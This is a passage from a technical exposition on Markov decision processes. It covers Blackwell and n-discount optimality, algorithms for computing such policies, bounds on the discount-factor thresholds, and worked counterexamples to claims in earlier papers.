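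Veinott showed that n never needs to exceed the number of states. Dewanto and Gallagher mention a later refinement that lowers this bound by the number of recurrent classes under the Blackwell-optimal policy. A short argument with polynomials explains it.

Let V be the value of a Blackwell-optimal policy with transition matrix P and k recurrent classes in a model with N states, and take γ close enough to 1 for V to be optimal. Taking action a once in state s, and following the policy from then on, loses

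ℓ(s, a) = V(s) − r(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

which is never negative. By Cramer's rule, multiplying this loss by det(I − γP) gives a polynomial in γ of degree at most N. Unless it is 0 throughout, it contains the factor 1−γ at most N times. The determinant contains that factor exactly k times, once for each recurrent class. A loss that is not 0 is therefore close to c(1−γ)ᵐ near γ = 1, for some positive c and some m no larger than N−k.

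Any policy that takes action a in state s has a value at least ℓ(s, a) below V(s). This shortfall divided by (1−γ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ doesn't go to 0, so the policy is not (N−k)-discount-optimal. An (N−k)-discount-optimal policy therefore uses only actions with zero loss, and its value is V.

Since every policy has at least one recurrent class, n = N−1 is always enough, and some models need it. Suppose Y is absorbing and earns 0. In X, one action earns 2 and moves to Y. The other earns 1, moves to Y with probability 1/2, and otherwise stays in X. Both policies have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2 from X, where their discounted values are 2 and 2/(2−γ). They first differ in y₁, which is −2 from X for the first policy and −4 for the second, so this two-state model needs n = 1. Allamigeon and colleagues write that n = N−2 is enough in general, which is one too low here.

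For deterministic models with integer rewards between −W and W, they prove that a much smaller n, of order √(N(1 + log W)), is enough. From any state, a policy in a deterministic model follows a path into a cycle and repeats it. The loss from a single different action is then a fraction whose numerator is a polynomial in γ of degree at most N, with integer coefficients no larger than 8W, and whose denominator vanishes at most to second order at γ = 1. A polynomial can contain the factor 1−γ many times only if its degree or its coefficients are large. For example, (1−γ)³ = 1 − 3γ + 3γ² − γ³ already has coefficients of 3. A theorem on integer polynomials by Borwein, Erdélyi and Kós (1999) makes this precise and gives the square root in the bound.

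The same argument does not improve the bound when transitions are random. Clearing the fractions in the transition probabilities can make the integer coefficients grow exponentially with N, so their logarithm, and hence the bound, is again of order N.

### Solving one order after another

Since a finite number of terms is enough, we can compute a Blackwell-optimal policy by extending the methods for bias. The optimality equations continue in the same pattern. For n = 1, 2 and so on,

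yₙ₋₁(s) + yₙ(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) yₙ(s′)

where y₀ is the bias h, and the maximum runs only over actions that attained the maximum in all earlier equations. For n = 1 this is the third optimality equation, with y₁ in place of w. Allamigeon and colleagues sharpen a theorem of Veinott's, which implies that a policy is n-discount-optimal if its own terms satisfy the equations up to order n+1. Late fails at order 1. In A it scores y₁(D) = −3, while early scores y₁(B) = 0.

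Policy iteration can solve these equations, and Miller and Veinott (1969) gave the first such method for finding Blackwell-optimal policies. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* describes this kind of algorithm as repeatedly improving the policy at the current order and the next one. Once the terms up to order k are optimal, the algorithm drops the actions that fail the equations before order k and moves up one order. It must keep the actions that fail only at order k because some may become attractive after another switch, as moving from s₂ did when the bias stage went wrong in the two-state model.

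Cao and Zhang reach the same hierarchy without discounting or Laurent series. They show that the bias difference formula has a counterpart at every order. If two policies agree on all terms up to yₙ₋₁, with n at least 1, then the difference between their next terms is

yₙ′ − yₙ = H(Pyₙ − yₙ₋₁ − yₙ) + P*(Pyₙ₊₁ − yₙ − yₙ₊₁)

where H, P and P* belong to the policy with term yₙ′. The proof that policy iteration for the bias improves in every round therefore carries over, with yₙ in place of h and yₙ₊₁ in place of w.

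These methods can be slow. According to Hordijk and colleagues, Miller and Veinott's method may need N steps, and the linear system in the k-th step has about kN unknowns, for a total on the order of N⁷ operations. That figure cannot include every possible change of policy. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025), in *Efficient Computation of Blackwell Optimal Policies using Rational Functions*, note that the only known upper bound on the method's running time is exponential.

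Linear programming gives a better guarantee. O'Sullivan and Veinott (2017) extend the idea behind Denardo's three problems for the bias to a polynomial-time method. As Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan describe it, the method solves a sequence of decision problems, and the solution of each determines the input of the next. Some maximise the reward collected in transient states, and the others maximise a long-run average. The number of problems grows in proportion to n, and each has a linear program of polynomial size. Since n = N−1 is enough for Blackwell optimality, the method finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

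The guarantee is weakly polynomial, meaning the running time also depends on the number of digits in the rewards and probabilities. Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan consider the method very intricate and know of no implementation.

### Keeping the discount factor as a symbol

We could also avoid the hierarchy and solve a single discounted problem with γ above the Blackwell threshold, but the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Hordijk and colleagues leave the interest rate unspecified instead. For a fixed ρ, the discounted problem is the linear program that minimises Σ w(s) subject to

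(1+ρ) w(s) ≥ (1+ρ) r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′)

for every state s and action a. Each corner of the dual program corresponds to one policy. Hordijk and colleagues run the simplex method on the dual with rational functions of ρ in place of numbers.

The simplex method only needs to add, multiply, divide and compare its entries. We can already do the first three with rational functions, so we only need a rule for comparing them. We call a rational function positive if the coefficients of the lowest powers of ρ in its numerator and denominator have the same sign, which happens exactly when its value is positive for all small enough ρ > 0. This is also the sign of the first nonzero coefficient in the function's Laurent series. Comparing two functions therefore means comparing their Laurent coefficients in dictionary order, as before, but with no limit on the number of coefficients.

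The algorithm starts from any policy and searches for an action that would improve it under this comparison. If it finds one, it switches to that action in that one state and updates the table of rational functions. Every switch improves the objective, so no policy repeats, and the final policy is discount-optimal for all small enough ρ. Each switch takes on the order of AN³ operations, where A is the total number of state-action pairs.

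A longer version of the algorithm finds the optimal policy for every discount factor, and it produced the intervals in the taxicab table. It starts at γ = 0 with the highest immediate reward in each state, then finds the next discount factor at which some action becomes better. Smallwood's earlier procedure covers only a range that ends below 1, so it can't deliver a Blackwell-optimal policy. Memory limits both versions. Howard's example of when to replace a car has 40 states and 800 state-action pairs, so the algorithm's table has 32,000 entries, each with a polynomial of degree 40. In 1985, Hordijk and colleagues thought a mainframe could presumably handle a table of this size, but they recommended methods that exploit the structure of the problem.

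Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan use the symbolic comparison in policy iteration. They solve (I − γP)v = r with γ as a symbol, then compute the advantage of each action. The advantage is the value of taking the action once and then following the policy, minus the policy's value. To find the sign of an advantage near γ = 1, they remove all factors of 1−γ from its numerator and denominator and evaluate what remains at γ = 1.

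Suppose the run in the four-state model starts from quick. In A, the advantages are

- (11γ − 10)/(1−γ) for slow
- (−3γ² + 14γ − 10)/(1−γ) for late
- (8γ − 7)/(1−γ) for early

Multiplied by 1−γ, each action's advantage over quick equals 1 at γ = 1, so all three actions improve on quick when γ is near 1. Early's advantage exceeds late's by 3(1−γ). Dividing this difference by 1−γ gives 3, so early is the best choice. In the next round, the advantages over early are −3 for slow, −3(1−γ) for late and (7 − 8γ)/(1−γ) for quick. All are negative for γ near 1, so the method stops at the Blackwell-optimal policy, which chooses early. Ordinary policy iteration at γ = 0.8 would have stayed with quick, because early's advantage over quick is −3 there.

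Any rule for choosing which states to switch can use these comparisons. The algorithm then goes through the same policies as ordinary policy iteration at a discount factor extremely close to 1, so known bounds on the number of rounds still hold if they don't depend on γ. Each comparison takes only a polynomial factor more computation. This leads to two main results.

For deterministic models, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan give the first strongly polynomial algorithms for Blackwell-optimal policies, meaning that the number of operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. The faster one takes on the order of N⁴K operations for N states and K actions per state. It adapts an algorithm that finds the best paths of up to N steps from each state and uses them to identify the best cycle.

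For general models, they adapt a randomised version of the simplex method. It sets aside one randomly chosen action that the current policy doesn't use, solves the smaller model recursively, and checks whether the missing action would improve the result. If so, it switches to that action and repeats. The expected time is a polynomial in N and K times exp(O(√(N log N))). This grows faster than any polynomial, so O'Sullivan and Veinott's method has the better guarantee when the data have few digits, but the randomised method's bound does not depend on the number of digits.

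Random transitions make the symbolic calculations much slower. With an unoptimised program on a desktop computer, Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan solved deterministic models with up to 100 states in about three minutes. With random transitions, models with 10 to 15 states took minutes, and 20 states could take more than an hour, mainly because of the symbolic matrix inversion.

### Two players

Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for a single decision-maker. Suppose two players each control some of the states, and one wants to maximise the discounted value while the other wants to minimise it. A pair of policies is discount-optimal if neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. For every γ, some pair of stationary deterministic policies is discount-optimal. There are finitely many pairs of these policies and their value curves meet finitely often, so the proof that Blackwell-optimal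 policies exist also works for two players. Allamigeon and colleagues trace this result to Liggett and Lippman (1969).

A proposed pair of policies is easy to check, because it is Blackwell-optimal exactly when each policy is Blackwell-optimal in the ordinary Markov decision process obtained by fixing the other player's policy. Finding such a pair is harder, because the optimality equation has a maximum in some states and a minimum in others and so no longer reduces to a single linear program. Policy iteration still works at a fixed discount factor, but the known bound on its number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

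In October 2026, Allamigeon and colleagues listed finding polynomial-time algorithms for Blackwell optimality and n-discount optimality in these games as an open problem. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) instead gives a smoothed complexity guarantee for games without random transitions. Smoothed complexity measures the running time after small random changes to the input, so it gives less weight to rare, specially constructed hard cases.

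## Using a discount factor close to 1 instead

A common way to avoid the nested equations is to solve one discounted problem with γ close to 1 and keep the resulting policy. Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming all work on discounted problems without any condition on which states can reach which others, and every improvement to these methods applies here too. In the four-state model, this shortcut finds the Blackwell-optimal policy at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.8. How close to 1 γ must be depends on the criterion and the model.

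### The takeover point and the Blackwell threshold

A Blackwell-optimal policy is discount-optimal for every discount factor below 1 that is at or above some threshold. We call the smallest such threshold the policy's takeover point. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, all Blackwell-optimal policies have the same takeover point. The values of these policies are rational functions of the discount factor that agree on an interval just below 1, so they agree everywhere.

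When the discount factor is above the takeover point, the Blackwell-optimal policy is discount-optimal, but a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal may tie with it, and the solver may return that one. The Blackwell threshold lies above all such ties, so it can be higher than the takeover point. Grand-Clément and Petrik find that earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked the difference between the two. They illustrate it with a model in which the decision-maker chooses once among three actions and then passes through a fixed sequence of states to an absorbing state that earns 0.

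| Action | Rewards | Discounted value | Discount-optimal for | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 | γ up to 1/4 and from 1/2 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0, 6, −8, 0, … | 6γ − 8γ² | γ from 1/4 to 1/2 | −2 |
| a₃ | 0, 8/3, −16/9, 0, … | 1 − (16/9)(γ − 3/4)² | γ = 3/4 only | 8/9 |

Only a₁ is Blackwell-optimal, and its takeover point is 1/2. The value of a₃ rises to 1 at γ = 3/4 and then falls, so a₃ ties with a₁ at that point and the Blackwell threshold is 3/4. All three actions have a gain of 0, so using a discount factor close to 1 can produce a policy with lower bias in this model, but never lower gain. The model is unichain, so the unichain property does not rule out such ties.

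Above the takeover point, a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal can be discount-optimal only at isolated discount factors, because two different value curves meet at only finitely many points. In exact arithmetic, moving from γ = 0.75 to 0.76 removes the tie, but a solver that stops once it is within 0.001 of the best value could still return a₃ for any γ between about 0.726 and 0.774.

### How often the best policy can change

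The action a₁ is optimal on two separate intervals, and a₂ is optimal between them. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can change arbitrarily many times as γ varies. For any even number k of chosen discount factors, they construct a model with k + 2 states and two policies whose order reverses at exactly those discount factors. One action earns 1 and then nothing. The other leads through a chain of states, and its discounted value is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards along the chain. We can choose the rewards so that this polynomial equals 1 at the k chosen discount factors and 0.9 at γ = 0.

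The best action swaps at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 if the rewards along the chain are approximately 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. These rewards sum to 0.9, so the action that earns 1 immediately is best again above 0.8. The number of swaps is limited only by the number of states. In a model with N states, the difference between two policies' values from a given state is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor. The numerator has degree at most 2N−1 and one of its roots is 1, so the two policies can swap at most 2N−2 times from that state.

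A policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 is therefore not necessarily Blackwell-optimal. If the optimal action changes at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9999, the chain is best at all three discount factors, but the other action is Blackwell-optimal. Choosing the chain loses little here, because the total rewards differ by only 0.00001. In other models, the same mistake can lose the whole gain.

### How near is near enough for the best gain

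The gain threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is gain-optimal. Boone bounds it using the fact, from the section on evaluating a policy, that the discounted value v(s) differs from g(s)/(1−γ) by at most the span of the bias.

1. Let g and h be the optimal gain and bias, and let π be a policy whose gain g_π(s) is below g(s) for some state s.
2. From s, a bias-optimal policy has a discounted value of at least g(s)/(1−γ) − span(h).
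3. From s, π has a discounted value of at most g_π(s)/(1−γ) + span(h_π).
4. The bias-optimal policy is therefore strictly better from s whenever (g(s) − g_π(s))/(1−γ) > span(h) + span(h_π).

Solving for γ, we find that π cannot be discount-optimal if

γ > 1 − (g(s) − g_π(s)) / (span(h) + span(h_π))

The gain threshold is at most the largest value of the right-hand side over all policies π and states s with g_π(s) < g(s).

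In the four-state model, only quick from A falls short of the optimal gain, by 1. Quick's bias has a span of 10 and the optimal bias has a span of 3, so the bound is 1 − 1/(10 + 3) = 12/13, or about 0.923. The bound is higher than the true threshold because it assumes that quick's advantage in bias over early could be as large as 13. From A, early has a bias of 2 and quick's advantage is only 8, so the true threshold is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, or 0.875.

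Boone also gives a model in which the bound is exact. One action leads to a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other gives a single bonus and then slightly less than 1 per step. With a bonus of 10 and a permanent loss of 0.1 per step, the threshold is 1 − 0.1/10 = 0.99. A small gain gap or a large bias pushes the threshold towards 1.

We can rarely compute this bound directly because it involves every policy that is not gain-optimal. For ergodic models, in which all states form a single aperiodic recurrent class under every policy, Boone replaces it with

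1 − Δ / (2 · span(r) · D)

Here Δ is the smallest positive gap in gain, span(r) is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, and D is the longest expected travel time between two states under any policy. We can find Δ by forcing each action in turn and recomputing the optimal gain. To find D, we make each state in turn absorbing, give every other state a reward of 1, and compute the highest bias. Both computations take polynomial time. With rewards between 0 and 1, travel times of up to 50 steps and a gap of 0.01, the bound is 0.9999.

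A nearly optimal gain is easier to guarantee if the optimal gain g is the same from every state. Suppose π is discount-optimal with value V, so that V = r + γPV. Multiplying both sides by the limiting matrix P* of P shows that π has gain P*r = (1−γ)P*V. In every state, V is at least g/(1−γ) − span(h), where h is the optimal bias, so the gain of π is at least g − (1−γ)·span(h). If span(h) is 50, for example, then with γ = 0.999 the gain of π is at most 0.05 below g.

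*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) cites a similar guarantee for weakly communicating models. The guarantee does not extend to models where the optimal gain depends on the state. At γ = 0.8, the formula would limit the loss in the four-state model to 0.6, but quick loses 1 per step because it moves the process to a state with a lower optimal gain.

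### Why no discount factor works for every model

Grand-Clément and Petrik show that no single discount factor, such as 0.9999, is enough for all models of a given size, even with two states and no randomness. In the first state of their example, the decision-maker can stay and earn 0, or earn −1 and move to the second state, where they earn ε > 0 at every step forever.

At interest rate ρ, an income of ε per step from the next step on is worth ε/ρ, so moving is better when ε/ρ > 1. The Blackwell threshold is therefore at ρ = ε, or γ = 1/(1+ε), which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. The gain threshold is the same, since staying has a gain of 0 and moving has a gain of ε.

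A general bound must therefore depend on how finely the rewards and probabilities are specified. The usual assumption is that rewards are integers between −W and W and transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. Any model with rational rewards and probabilities can be put in this form, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant does not change which policies are optimal. In the two-state model with ε = 1/1000, multiplying the rewards by 1000 gives W = 1000.

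### Bounding the Blackwell threshold

The bounds hold because a polynomial with integer coefficients cannot have a positive root too close to 0. Allamigeon and colleagues (October 2026) use the interest rate ρ as the variable, so a discount factor close to 1 corresponds to ρ close to 0. They also use the loss ℓ(s, a) from the previous section, which is the discounted value lost by taking action a once in state s and then following a Blackwell-optimal policy.

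1. At the threshold, some policy σ that is not Blackwell-optimal ties with a Blackwell-optimal policy π. This holds because there are finitely many policies and their values change continuously with ρ.
2. Both policies are discount-optimal there, so every action of σ has a loss of 0 at the threshold.
3. At least one of these losses is not 0 for every ρ, since otherwise σ would have the same values as π everywhere and would be Blackwell-optimal. The threshold is a root of that loss.
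4. The loss is a ratio of polynomials in ρ. Multiplying by its denominator leaves a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a degree of at most N−1, where N is the number of states.
5. A result of Cauchy's gives the distance from 0. Divide the polynomial by a power of ρ if necessary, so that its constant term is not 0. This term is a whole number, so its size is at least 1. If no coefficient is larger than H in size and ρ < 1/(2H), the other terms add up to less than H(ρ + ρ² + …), which is less than 1. They cannot cancel the constant term, so every positive root is at least 1/(2H).

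In the four-state model, the loss of quick in A is 3 + 1/ρ − 10. Multiplying it by ρ gives the polynomial 1 − 7ρ, whose root is 1/7. The loss of slow is 3 and the loss of late is 3ρ/(1+ρ), so neither has a positive root. The threshold is therefore ρ = 1/7, or γ = 7/8.

Allamigeon and colleagues show that no coefficient is larger than 2W·Mᴺ⁻¹·C(N+1, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Cauchy's result then gives, for the interest rate at the Blackwell threshold,

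1/ρ ≤ 4W · Mᴺ⁻¹ · C(N+1, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋)

Solving the discounted problem at any interest rate below this lower bound on ρ always returns a Blackwell-optimal policy. In the four-state model, N = 4, W = 10 and M = 1, so 1/ρ is at most 4 · 10 · 10 = 400, while its true value is 7. The formula therefore requires a discount factor above 400/401, or about 0.9975.

The bound has improved quickly. For N = 5, M = 10 and W = 1, successive papers guarantee the following:

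| Source | Polynomials compared | 1/(1−γ) at the threshold is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023 | any two policies, degree up to 2N−1 | more than 10¹³⁰ |
| Gaubert and colleagues, 2025 | any two policies, degree up to 2N−1 | about 10¹⁴ |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, 2026 | policies that differ in one state, degree up to N−1 | 800,001 |

Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first bound for Markov decision processes with no condition on the chains. They treated the threshold and 1 as two roots of a polynomial in γ and applied a general theorem on the distance between any two roots. The number of digits in their bound grows with the square of N. Gaubert and colleagues used a sharper estimate for the distance between a root and 1, so the number of digits grows in proportion to N. Allamigeon and colleagues reduced the polynomial's degree by changing one action at a time, and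 kept the coefficients small by using ρ instead of γ.

They also construct models in which the threshold is a root of an irreducible polynomial of degree N−1 whose coefficients are almost as large as their bound allows. Further progress will therefore need information about the roots beyond the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. Both groups' bounds also hold for the two-player games described in the previous section.

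### Models that need a very patient decision-maker

Allamigeon and colleagues use a ladder-like model to show how much of this bound is necessary. At the bottom, the decision-maker can wait, with reward 0, or try to climb, with reward −(2W−1). An attempt moves the process up one step with probability 1/M. Each later step succeeds with the same probability, and any failure returns the process to the bottom. The top state is absorbing and gives reward 1 at every step. Adding W−1 to every reward puts them all between −W and W without changing which policy is best.

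An attempt reaches the top with probability 1/Mᴺ⁻¹, since it needs N−1 successes in a row. Setting its cost equal to its expected discounted prize gives the threshold:

(2W−1) · Mᴺ⁻¹ · ρ · (1+ρ)ᴺ⁻² = 1

Hence 1/ρ is at least (2W−1)·Mᴺ⁻¹. With five states, M = 10 and W = 1, each attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/10,000, and 1/ρ at the threshold is about 10,003. The worst case for models of this size is therefore between 10,000 and 800,000. The general upper and lower bounds contain the same power of M, but only the upper bound contains the factor C(N+1, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋), which roughly doubles with each extra state. Whether this factor is necessary is an open problem.

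At γ = 0.9999, the income at the top is worth 9,999 from the next step on, so it's still better to wait at the bottom, and the discount-optimal policy has a gain of 0. A decision-maker who keeps trying reaches the top with probability 1 and has a gain of 1. Solving this model at γ = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 gives the same wrong answer. Earlier constructions were less extreme. In a model by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan, which needs only rewards of 0 and 1, 1/ρ at the threshold grows like 2^(N/3).

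### Thresholds for gain, bias and the orders between

If we only need n-discount optimality, a lower discount factor may be enough. The threshold of order n is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is n-discount-optimal, so n = −1 gives the gain threshold and n = 0 the threshold for bias. None of these thresholds is higher than the Blackwell threshold. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the interest rate at the threshold of order n satisfies

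1/ρ ≤ 4W · Mᴺ⁻¹ · C(N+1, min{n + Λ + 2, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋})

Here Λ depends on how many recurrent classes the process can reach after the action in one state changes. In unichain models, Λ is at most 2. An earlier result by Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz covered random transitions only in the unichain case.

The saving comes from polynomials whose first coefficients are 0. After we divide them by a power of ρ, the coefficients that matter are smaller. For a unichain model with 20 states, the last factor is 352,716 for Blackwell optimality but only 1,330 for gain optimality. The factor Mᴺ⁻¹ remains. In general models we cannot avoid it even for gain optimality, because the policy that waits at the bottom of the ladder has a gain of 0.

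Without random transitions, M = 1 and Λ is at most 2, so the bound is much smaller:

1/ρ ≤ 4W · C(N+1, min{n + 4, ⌊(N+1)/2⌋})

For the gain, the bound on 1/ρ grows like WN³, the same rate Zwick and Paterson found in 1996. In a deterministic model with 100 states and rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the bound is 666,600 for the gain and about 16 million for the bias. The general formula for Blackwell optimality gives a bound of about 8 · 10²⁹.

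We can improve on the last figure because in deterministic models an order n of about √(N(1 + log W)) guarantees Blackwell optimality. For fixed W, inserting this n gives 1/ρ ≤ exp(c√N log N) for some constant c. If the rewards are larger, but log W is still well below N, a bound based on the Mahler measure is stronger. The Mahler measure of a polynomial is the absolute value of its leading coefficient times the absolute values of all roots outside the unit circle. Gaubert and colleagues introduced this approach to the Blackwell threshold, but they relied on a 1995 theorem that was stated without a necessary condition. Allamigeon and colleagues corrected the result.

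To find deterministic models with high thresholds, we can start from any polynomial with whole-number coefficients and a root between 0 and 1. The decision-maker either stays put and earns 0 or goes round a loop whose rewards are the polynomial's coefficients, starting with the constant term. The loop is better exactly where the polynomial is positive, so the Blackwell threshold is the largest root below 1. For example, rewards of 1, −1 and −1 give the polynomial 1 − γ − γ² and a threshold of about 0.618.

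The worst deterministic threshold therefore depends on how close to 1 the root of such a polynomial can be, which is an old mathematical question. Allamigeon and colleagues extend a known construction to obtain models in which 1/ρ exceeds W·exp(c(N log N)^(1/3)) for some constant c > 0. The gap between this lower bound and the upper bound has not been closed.

### What it costs to solve near 1

Each pass of value iteration multiplies the error by γ, so gaining one decimal digit of accuracy takes about 2.3/(1−γ) passes. At the guaranteed discount factor for five states, M = 10 and W = 1, each digit takes about 1.8 million passes, which is feasible for a model this small. With ten states, each digit takes about 4 trillion passes.

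The known general bound on the number of rounds of policy iteration also grows with 1/(1−γ). Grand-Clément and Petrik quote it as being on the order of N²K/(1−γ) · log(1/(1−γ)) for K actions per state. This is only an upper bound, but Zhong and Ye show that Howard's policy iteration can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with N on deterministic discounted models with at most two actions per state. Their discount factor is 1 − 1/(4ᴺR), where R is the size of the largest reward before a uniform shift that makes all rewards nonnegative. The number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial when the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 88. Both algorithms are polynomial if γ is fixed, so the difficulty comes from letting γ approach 1 as the model grows. On deterministic models, the variant of policy iteration that changes one action at a time needs only polynomially many rounds,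 whatever γ is.

Such cases may be rare in practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* runs policy iteration with the discount factors 1 − e⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2 and so on, instead of starting at the worst-case bound. With a little random noise in the rewards, the expected running time on deterministic models is polynomial, both for games and for a single decision-maker. This doesn't extend to random transitions, where policy iteration can take more than polynomial time even with noise. Noise in the data causes a separate problem if we have to estimate the model. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* proves that a learner can be sure of its answer after finitely many observations only if the Bellman-optimal policy is unique.

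Rounding errors also limit how close to 1 γ can be. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value grows like 1/(1−γ), while a difference that first appears in yₙ shrinks like (1−γ)ⁿ. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, early is worth 1,000,000,002 from A, and late is worth 3 · 10⁻⁹ less. Double-precision numbers of this size are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the computer stores the same value for both policies. A larger γ makes a mistake about the gain less likely but makes late harder to tell from early. The symbolic comparisons of Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan avoid this rounding problem because they never substitute a number for γ.

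Linear programming avoids the growth with 1/(1−γ) because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write down the model and γ, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1−γ). For 100 states, M = 10 and W = 1, the guaranteed 1/ρ has 129 digits. Value iteration would need about 1/ρ passes, but solving a linear program only requires arithmetic on longer numbers. Even the much larger bound from 2023 has a number of digits that is polynomial in the size of the model, so Grand-Clément and Petrik could compute a Blackwell-optimal policy with on the order of N⁵K²Q arithmetic operations, where Q is the total number of bits in the rewards and probabilities.

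This guarantee requires exact arithmetic. Double-precision numbers just below 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so an ordinary solver would round the discount factor for the 100-state model to exactly 1. If only the gain matters, the linear program from the section on gain-optimal policies avoids the problem because it has no discount factor.

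## Telling whether the criteria agree, and choosing one

Discounting with a factor close to 1 can replace the other criteria only if we know that the factor is close enough, and it may require a lot of computation. For some models, we can show that the same policy is optimal under several criteria without finding a threshold for the discount factor. For other models, the decision-maker has to choose a criterion.

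### Conditions under which the criteria agree

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is bias-optimal, and every bias-optimal policy is gain-optimal. The criteria disagree when a wider set contains policies that a narrower one excludes. Each of these conditions limits such disagreements:

- Actions don't affect transitions. The choice then changes only the immediate reward, so taking the highest reward in every state is discount-optimal for every γ and therefore Blackwell-optimal. Taking a lower reward in a recurrent state reduces the gain, and taking one in a transient state reduces the bias. The discounted, bias and Blackwell criteria therefore accept exactly the same policies, but the gain criterion also accepts lower rewards in transient states. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* mentions the extreme case of bandits, which are repeated choices with no state at all, where all the orders of optimality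 coincide.
- Only one policy is gain-optimal. Some Blackwell-optimal policy always exists and has to be gain-optimal, so it is this one. If we remove slow and late from the four-state model, early is the only gain-optimal policy, and therefore also the only bias- and Blackwell-optimal one. A discounted solver still needs γ above 7/8 to find it.
- Only one policy is Bellman-optimal. It is then also the only bias-optimal and the only Blackwell-optimal policy, because every bias-optimal policy is Bellman-optimal. Other policies may still be gain-optimal. If we remove only late from the four-state model, early is the only Bellman-optimal policy, but slow has the same gain.
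- The discount factor is above the Blackwell threshold. Every discount-optimal policy is then Blackwell-optimal by definition, and so also bias- and gain-optimal. The converse fails, since slow is gain-optimal but not discount-optimal at γ = 0.9.

To check whether a gain-optimal policy is the only one, we can force each action it doesn't use in turn and recompute the optimal gain, as Boone does to find the smallest gap in gain. If every forced action lowers the gain from some state, no other policy is gain-optimal.

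A test that requires less computation uses only the gain and bias of a Bellman-optimal policy π. Suppose that in every state, every other action that preserves the optimal gain gives a strictly lower value in the bias equation. Then π is the only bias-optimal policy, and so the only Blackwell-optimal one. Any other gain-optimal policy must attain the maximum in the bias equation in its own recurrent states, so it takes the same actions and has the same bias as π there. It can differ from π only in transient states, and each visit to a state where it differs lowers its bias relative to π's.

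A policy can pass this test even when several policies are Bellman-optimal. Suppose that staying in state X or Y earns 1 and moving between them earns 0. The policy that stays in both states has a bias of 0 everywhere. Staying then scores 1 and moving scores 0, so the policy passes. The policy that moves from X to Y and stays there has a bias of −1 in X. Staying and moving then both score 0 in X, so this policy is Bellman-optimal too.

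### Recurrent states do not guarantee agreement

Slow loses its reward in a transient state, but gain and bias need not agree even if all states are recurrent under every policy. In state 1 of the following model, action a earns 4 and leads to state 2. Action b earns 3 and leads to state 2 or back to state 1, each with probability 1/2. State 2 earns 0 and leads back to state 1. Both states are recurrent under both policies.

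| Action in state 1 | Share of time in states 1 and 2 | Gain | Bias of states 1 and 2 | Discounted value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 1, −1 | 4/((1−γ)(1+γ)) |
| b | 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | 2/3, −4/3 | 6/((1−γ)(2+γ)) |

The value of a from state 1 exceeds that of b by 2/((1+γ)(2+γ)), which is positive at every γ and tends to 1/3, the difference in bias, as γ goes to 1. The difference from state 2 is γ times as large. Action a is therefore better from both states for every γ above 0, so only a is Blackwell-optimal, although both policies are gain-optimal.

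Both policies have relative values (0, −2), but policy b spends more time in state 1. Its average relative value is therefore higher, and subtracting this average gives it a lower bias. In recurrent models, the biases of any two gain-optimal policies differ by the same amount in every state.

This contradicts Dewanto and Gallagher, who write that "a gain optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal in recurrent MDPs", reasoning that such models have no transient states. Their paper assumes aperiodic chains, and action a produces a chain of period 2, but a small change to the model makes every chain aperiodic. If the process stays in state 2 with probability 1/2, and a earns 6 and b earns 4, then both gains are again 2 and the biases are (8/3, −4/3) for a and (2, −2) for b. Action a again has the higher discounted value for every γ above 0. Their statement is true if only one policy is gain-optimal.

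Boone remarks in a proof that the Bellman equations "automatically guarantee bias-optimality" if all policies have the same recurrent states. This is also too strong. With the gain and bias of b, both actions in state 1 score 8/3, so b satisfies the equations, but its bias is not optimal. The remark is correct if all policies also have the same stationary distributions on those states. Boone's proof covers only models in which every policy ends up in a single absorbing state, where this condition holds, so the error does not affect his bound on the gain threshold.

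Solms (2021) goes further in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, claiming that a model with no transient states has only one gain-optimal policy. Solms reasons that policy iteration improves the bias only in transient states. In the model above, ordinary policy iteration does stop at b if it starts there, but only because it compares actions by relative value and finds a tie.

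A small change in reward breaks an exact tie like this. If b earns 3 + ε instead of 3, it is the only gain-optimal policy, and the criteria agree again for γ close enough to 1. But b is discount-optimal only when γ is at least (1−ε)/(1+ε), which is about 0.98 for ε = 0.01. So when two policies nearly tie in gain, the discount-optimal policy for a fixed γ can still be the one with lower gain.

### What a discount factor can represent

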